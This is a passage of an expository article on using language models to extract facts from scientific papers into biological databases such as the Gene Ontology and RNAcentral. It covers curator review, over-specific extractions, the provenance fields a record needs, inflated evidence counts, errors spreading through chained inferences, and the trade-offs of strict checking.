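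Niyonkuru and colleagues accept a broader term when the ontology has no exact match. A broader term is safe for a report about some patients, but it can carry very little information. In 9 of the 37 published examples, the symptom is "phenotypic abnormality", which covers almost any abnormal feature. One of these entries lists vaccination as preventing "phenotypic abnormality" in a form of spinal muscular atrophy. The source may well support that, but it is too vague to be of much use to a doctor.

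AutoMAxO has a separate field for chemicals, so an entry can record both the class of treatment and the particular drug. If the abstract names only the class, however, the model could fill that field with a drug from its background knowledge. The paper does not report how often this happened.

### Database rules on extracted entries

Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, review the use of AI at the databases that two international programmes recognise as core resources for biology. They know of no case in which one of these databases has added model-extracted data without human oversight. Many of them work on such databases, so they are well placed to know, but they did not carry out an audit.

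The Gene Ontology explicitly requires a trained curator to check the experimental evidence and the choice of term before a model-extracted link between a gene and a function can become a standard experimental entry. Smaller projects have similar controls. *A curation system of rice trait ontology with reliable interoperation* describes a platform on which only authenticated experts can add, merge or remove terms. The platform's developers also manually checked the evidence supplied by a language model for unsupported content.

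Databases have published summaries written by models more readily. According to Wood and colleagues, InterPro, a database of protein families, had more than 3,000 in 2024. RNAcentral, a database of RNA molecules, has more than 4,600, each of which a language model compares with its source sentences. Programs do not usually derive further conclusions from a summary, so it is easier to correct or ignore than a database entry.

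The Gene Ontology rule has already excluded a large set of results. *GOFlowLLM* (Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) used an open model, QwQ-32B, to extract facts about microRNAs, short RNA molecules that reduce the activity of genes. The model follows the flowchart that human curators use, answering yes or no at each step and quoting a passage as evidence. It processed 6,996 articles in 58 hours and proposed 2,538 entries from 1,785 of them. Nobody has reviewed the full set, so the results are on RNAcentral's website, labelled as extracted by a language model.

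Curators checked 60 of the articles and judged the chosen term correct for 52 (87%). The model could choose between a general term, for a microRNA silencing a gene, and two narrower terms that specify how:

| Term | Chosen | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Silences the gene (general) | 8 | 8 |
| Silences it by blocking protein production | 10 | 5 |
| Silences it by breaking down the gene's messenger RNA | 42 | 39 |

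In all eight errors, the model chose a more specific term than the experiments justified, usually because it misread the results of an assay that measures RNA levels. Background knowledge does not seem to have caused these errors, but the resulting records, like the lisinopril statement, are narrower than their sources.

### Approving without opening the paper

With GOFlowLLM, curators needed 5 to 10 minutes per article instead of about 30. They usually did not need to open the article, because the model's reasoning and quotations gave them enough information to decide.

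The software restricts the model to quoting exact passages from the article, so the wording of the quotations can be trusted. But the software can search only part of the article at a time, and it sometimes missed the best passage. Some articles reported a necessary experiment in full only in supplementary files, which the model could not read. A curator who reads only the model's report may not learn that another part of the article weakens the evidence the model selected.

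Another risk is that curators approve entries out of habit. AutoMAxO's reviewers rejected about 94 of every 100 candidates, so they had reason to stay suspicious. A GOFlowLLM reviewer who approved everything would be right about 87% of the time, and better models will make approval more routine. Neither project measured how often reviewers approved a bad entry. Database maintainers could measure this by adding deliberately unsupported statements, including over-specific ones, to the queue and counting how many the curators catch.

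Wood and colleagues cite a study of model-written ontology definitions in which more experienced curators were better at finding flaws. But they put the number of full-time professional curators at only 100 to 200 worldwide.

Entries made entirely by people also contain errors. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* reports mistakes in Gemma, a carefully curated database of gene-activity experiments, many of which came from the original sources. A fair comparison would apply the same check to human and model-extracted entries.

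### What a stored record needs

A later user can repeat a curator's check only if the record contains enough information. For the two-patient report on ACE inhibitors, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | An unidentified ACE inhibitor induced angio-oedema in two patients | Distinguishes "some" from "every" |
| Source | Identifier and version of the paper | Lets the database respond to a correction or retraction |
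| Quotation | The exact words of the title | Lets a reader compare the statement with its evidence |
| Location | Title | Lets a reader find the context |
| Extraction | Model version, prompt, schema and date | Identifies other entries from a faulty set-up |
| Ontology release | Version number | Shows what the terms meant at the time |
| Review | Reviewer, date, and whether they read the quotation or the whole paper | Shows how thorough the check was |
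| Basis | Stated or inferred, with any premises | Keeps inferences out of counts of direct evidence |

Working databases already store some of these fields. The Monarch Initiative, which combines biological databases into a knowledge graph, records the publications, the type of evidence and the original database for each Gene Ontology entry. It also records the kind of knowledge and whether a person or a program produced the entry. Quotations are less common. Green and colleagues note that curators usually cite a whole article, so anyone checking such an entry has to find the relevant passage again.

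Recording the ontology release matters because terms change. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025) reports that the ontology gained 768 terms and lost 4,173 in three years. When GOFlowLLM reprocessed ten articles that people had curated under older guidelines, it reproduced only three of the original terms, yet curators judged nine of its ten answers correct. The guidelines had since added a narrower term, so without a date and a version, the older entries would look like mistakes.

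The findings of *Assessing the effectiveness of ontology-grounded AI term extraction using OntoGPT* (Hodgson, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) support recording the model version. The researchers used OntoGPT, the software package that includes SPIRES, with GPT-4o to extract 11 kinds of information from 80 papers on restoring coastal wetlands. Repeated runs in March 2025 agreed with one another 99.4% of the time, but they exactly matched a run from December 2024 only 72.4% of the time, or 90.0% when small differences in wording were allowed. The researchers suggest that random variation, or changes to the model or the ontologies, may explain the difference.

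The same study shows why a record should distinguish stated facts from inferred ones. Average precision was 58%, partly because the scoring program did not recognise synonyms such as "grassland" and "prairie". The researchers examined 35 answers the model gave where the human reviewer had recorded nothing. They concluded that none were hallucinated, by which they meant that the model had not produced anything absent from the paper.

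Some of those answers were still unsupported. Most of these were dates that appeared in the paper, but not necessarily as the start or end of restoration or monitoring, which the field required. For example, if a paper gives 2012 as the year of a survey and the model enters it as the year restoration began, the record is wrong. In another case, the model gave the wrong species, although the paper mentioned the genus (the broader group to which a species belongs). If the paper named only the genus, this was an over-specific substitution.

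From one paper on mangrove restoration, the model extracted "plant mangroves" as the action, although the paper did not explicitly say that anyone had planted them. Hodgson and colleagues accept this as a correct inference, and it may be, but people also restore mangroves by reopening water channels and letting the trees return on their own. If the record labelled the action as inferred, a reader comparing restoration methods would know to check it.

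### When papers count as evidence they do not contain

An unsupported statement can do harm even if it is true, because it credits a paper with a finding the paper does not report. Suppose a database covers treatments for a form of epilepsy. Three papers report that drug A reduces seizures, and four report the same for drug B. Six more report only that "an anticonvulsant" helped, and the extractor writes "drug A" for all six because it is the best-known drug in the class.

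| | Papers that name the drug | Papers wrongly credited to it | Count in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Drug B | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Drug B has more direct evidence, but drug A now appears to have more than twice as much. A system that ranks candidates by frequency, as AutoMAxO does, would put drug A first. AutoMAxO calls this frequency a "confidence score", although it also rises when a model repeats the same mistake.

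The inflated count can make a reader far too certain. Suppose the reader starts with even odds that drug A works, and each independent paper doubles the odds. Three papers give odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, while nine give 512 to 1, or 99.8%. Drug A may work, but the evidence justifies only the 89% figure.

The error also makes the database harder to correct. If journals retracted all three papers that name drug A, the database should have no direct evidence left for the drug, but it would still show six papers.

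### Errors along a chain of facts

Programs also combine stored facts to reach new conclusions. For example, a program might propose a drug as a treatment for a disease because the drug blocks a protein, the protein drives a process and the process causes the disease. For this use, it matters most that each fact is true, since a true fact with a bad citation still supports the conclusion.

If each fact has a 97% chance of being true, independently of the others, the probability that all three are true is 0.97³, or about 91%. For a chain of ten facts, it is 74%.

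Searching for surprising results raises the share of errors further. If 3% of facts are wrong, about 913 of 1,000 three-step chains would be sound and 87 would contain an error. False facts create connections that nobody has seen before, so the faulty chains may be more likely to look like new discoveries. If 10% of them do, compared with 1% of the sound chains, the program would report about nine faulty discoveries and nine sound ones, and half of its list would be wrong.

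One stored fact can also support many conclusions. According to Wood and colleagues, about 1.2 million manually curated Gene Ontology entries support more than a billion inferred ones, many of them made by transferring a gene's function to related genes in other species. Each curated entry therefore supports more than 800 inferred ones on average, so a single error may spread widely.

A model's background knowledge can bring back errors that curators have already removed. Biologists once thought the protein STK19 was a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules, but later work found no such activity. Wood and colleagues warn that outdated findings persist in language models because older papers often outweigh newer corrections. A model that added "kinase" when extracting information from a new paper on STK19 would attribute a discredited claim to that paper.

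Databases need to recheck entries after storing them. *Using Agentic AI to Review GO Standard Annotations* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents look up the evidence for existing Gene Ontology entries and recommend actions such as keeping an entry, changing its term or removing it for lack of evidence. According to the presentation, these agents may occasionally hallucinate too, so their recommendations need review.

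### Training on stored facts

Developers can use stored statements, paired with their source texts, to train new extractors. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, tested what happens when the texts and statements do not match.

The researchers studied hallucination in training texts written by a language model. Given the fact that Ted lives in New York, a model might write that he lives in New York, "which has a population of 8.4 million". The researchers call the extra fact a hallucination because the training labels do not include it. This leaves the labels incomplete, which is the reverse of a database entry that states something its source does not support.

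In one test, they removed one label from every sentence-level example that had at least two, leaving the texts unchanged. This removed 28.1% of all labels. In another, they added text from an unrelated example without adding its labels. They also compared an extractor trained on the longer texts of DocRED, where many labels are missing, with one trained on a more completely labeled version.

| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
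|---|---|---|
| Sentences, complete labels | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Sentences, some labels removed | 91.4 | 73.9 |
| Sentences, unlabelled text added | 93.1 | 73.0 |
| Sentences, facts of irrelevant types added | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| Documents, more complete labels | 89.9 | 68.8 |
| Documents, many labels missing | 94.9 | 29.6 |

The extractors learned to omit the kinds of facts that were missing from the labels. Extra facts mattered little if they belonged to types the extractor was not supposed to find. The sentence-level results are more reliable because the two document datasets may differ in other ways.

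The results of this experiment are more relevant to filters that reject supported statements than to filters that accept unsupported ones. The filters on climate-science papers discarded more than a third of the triples that the judge rated correct. If a developer used the remaining triples as complete labels for those papers, more facts would be missing than in the sentence-level test, and a new extractor might learn to overlook them. Labels containing facts that the text lacks would plausibly teach an extractor to add information, but this experiment does not show whether they do.

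### The price of strict checking

Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, measured some of the drawbacks of strict checking. Their system, MAGG, attaches evidence to each triple. Language models, which the paper calls "domain experts", then approve, revise or reject the triple. Using GPT-5 on 100 scientific abstracts, the researchers compared MAGG with a system that stored triples after only basic clean-up.

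| | Basic clean-up | MAGG |
|---|---|---|
| Triples stored | 2,881 | 1,077 |
| Precision | 0.066 | 0.129 |
| Recall | 0.271 | 0.199 |
| Tokens processed per abstract | 29,405 | 80,207 |

MAGG nearly doubled precision, but it lost more than a quarter of the recall and processed 2.7 times as much text. Precision is low in both columns partly because a triple counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the reference answers, and the set of reference answers was incomplete.

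Two human annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, compared 120 triples with their sources without knowing which system had stored them. Of the 40 triples that only MAGG had stored, 5 (12.5%) were unsupported, compared with 15 of the 40 (37.5%) that only the simpler system had stored. But MAGG's graph lacked the other 25 triples in the second group, which had at least partial support.

Revising a triple may avoid some of this loss. MAGG had revised 20 of the triples in the sample before storing them, and the annotators found at least partial support for all 20. That is too few triples to rule out a failure rate of more than 10%.

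Human checking also takes a lot of time. At 5 to 10 minutes per article, reviewing the 1,785 articles from which GOFlowLLM proposed entries would take about 150 to 300 hours. In the meantime, biologists searching the main database would miss the proposed facts, which are mostly correct. A strict rule can also exclude useful inferences that no single sentence states.

### Keeping inferences under a separate label

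A database can store an inferred statement and label it as such, so that readers don't mistake it for something the source paper reports. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes a method that keeps explicit and implicit triples apart. A language model checks each implicit triple, discards or corrects those it finds unsupported, and lists the explicit triples from which each remaining one follows. This list gives a reviewer specific premises to check, although the paper cautions that it is not a rigorous account of how the model reached its conclusion.

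The Gene Ontology has long used labels of this kind. Each entry has an evidence code, and "IBA" marks a function that curators inferred from related genes with a common ancestor. Such inferences are valuable. In the first version of the Gene Ontology Consortium's reviewed set, they covered 82% of human protein-coding genes, while experimental evidence alone covered 68%. Codes also let the Consortium withdraw a whole category of entries. Its *Best Practices* advises users to omit entries with the code "RCA", which the Consortium is retiring because too many of those entries were false.

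A label is less useful if the system converts it into a general confidence score. MAGG classifies the evidence for each triple as explicit, implicit or inferred, and multiplies the triple's confidence by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.7 accordingly. It also multiplies by the strength of the evidence, and can then add 0.15 if the triple agrees with facts already in the graph. Suppose that the lisinopril statement starts with a confidence of 0.9, and the system rates its evidence as inferred, with a strength of 0.9:

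0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567

The triple goes to a vote among several agents if its score is below 0.7. But if the graph already contains the same statement from another paper, the score rises to 0.717 and the triple skips the vote, although it still goes through later checks. Scoring truth and support separately would prevent evidence from one paper from making up for missing evidence in another.

The database should also use the label "inferred" only for conclusions that follow from recorded premises. "Drug A reduces seizures" does not follow from a report that an unidentified anticonvulsant reduced them, so labelling it "inferred" would present a guess as a conclusion. In the epilepsy example, the database should list three papers on drug A, four on drug B and six on an unidentified anticonvulsant. A search for drug A could still show those last six papers, under a heading that makes clear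 they may concern another drug.
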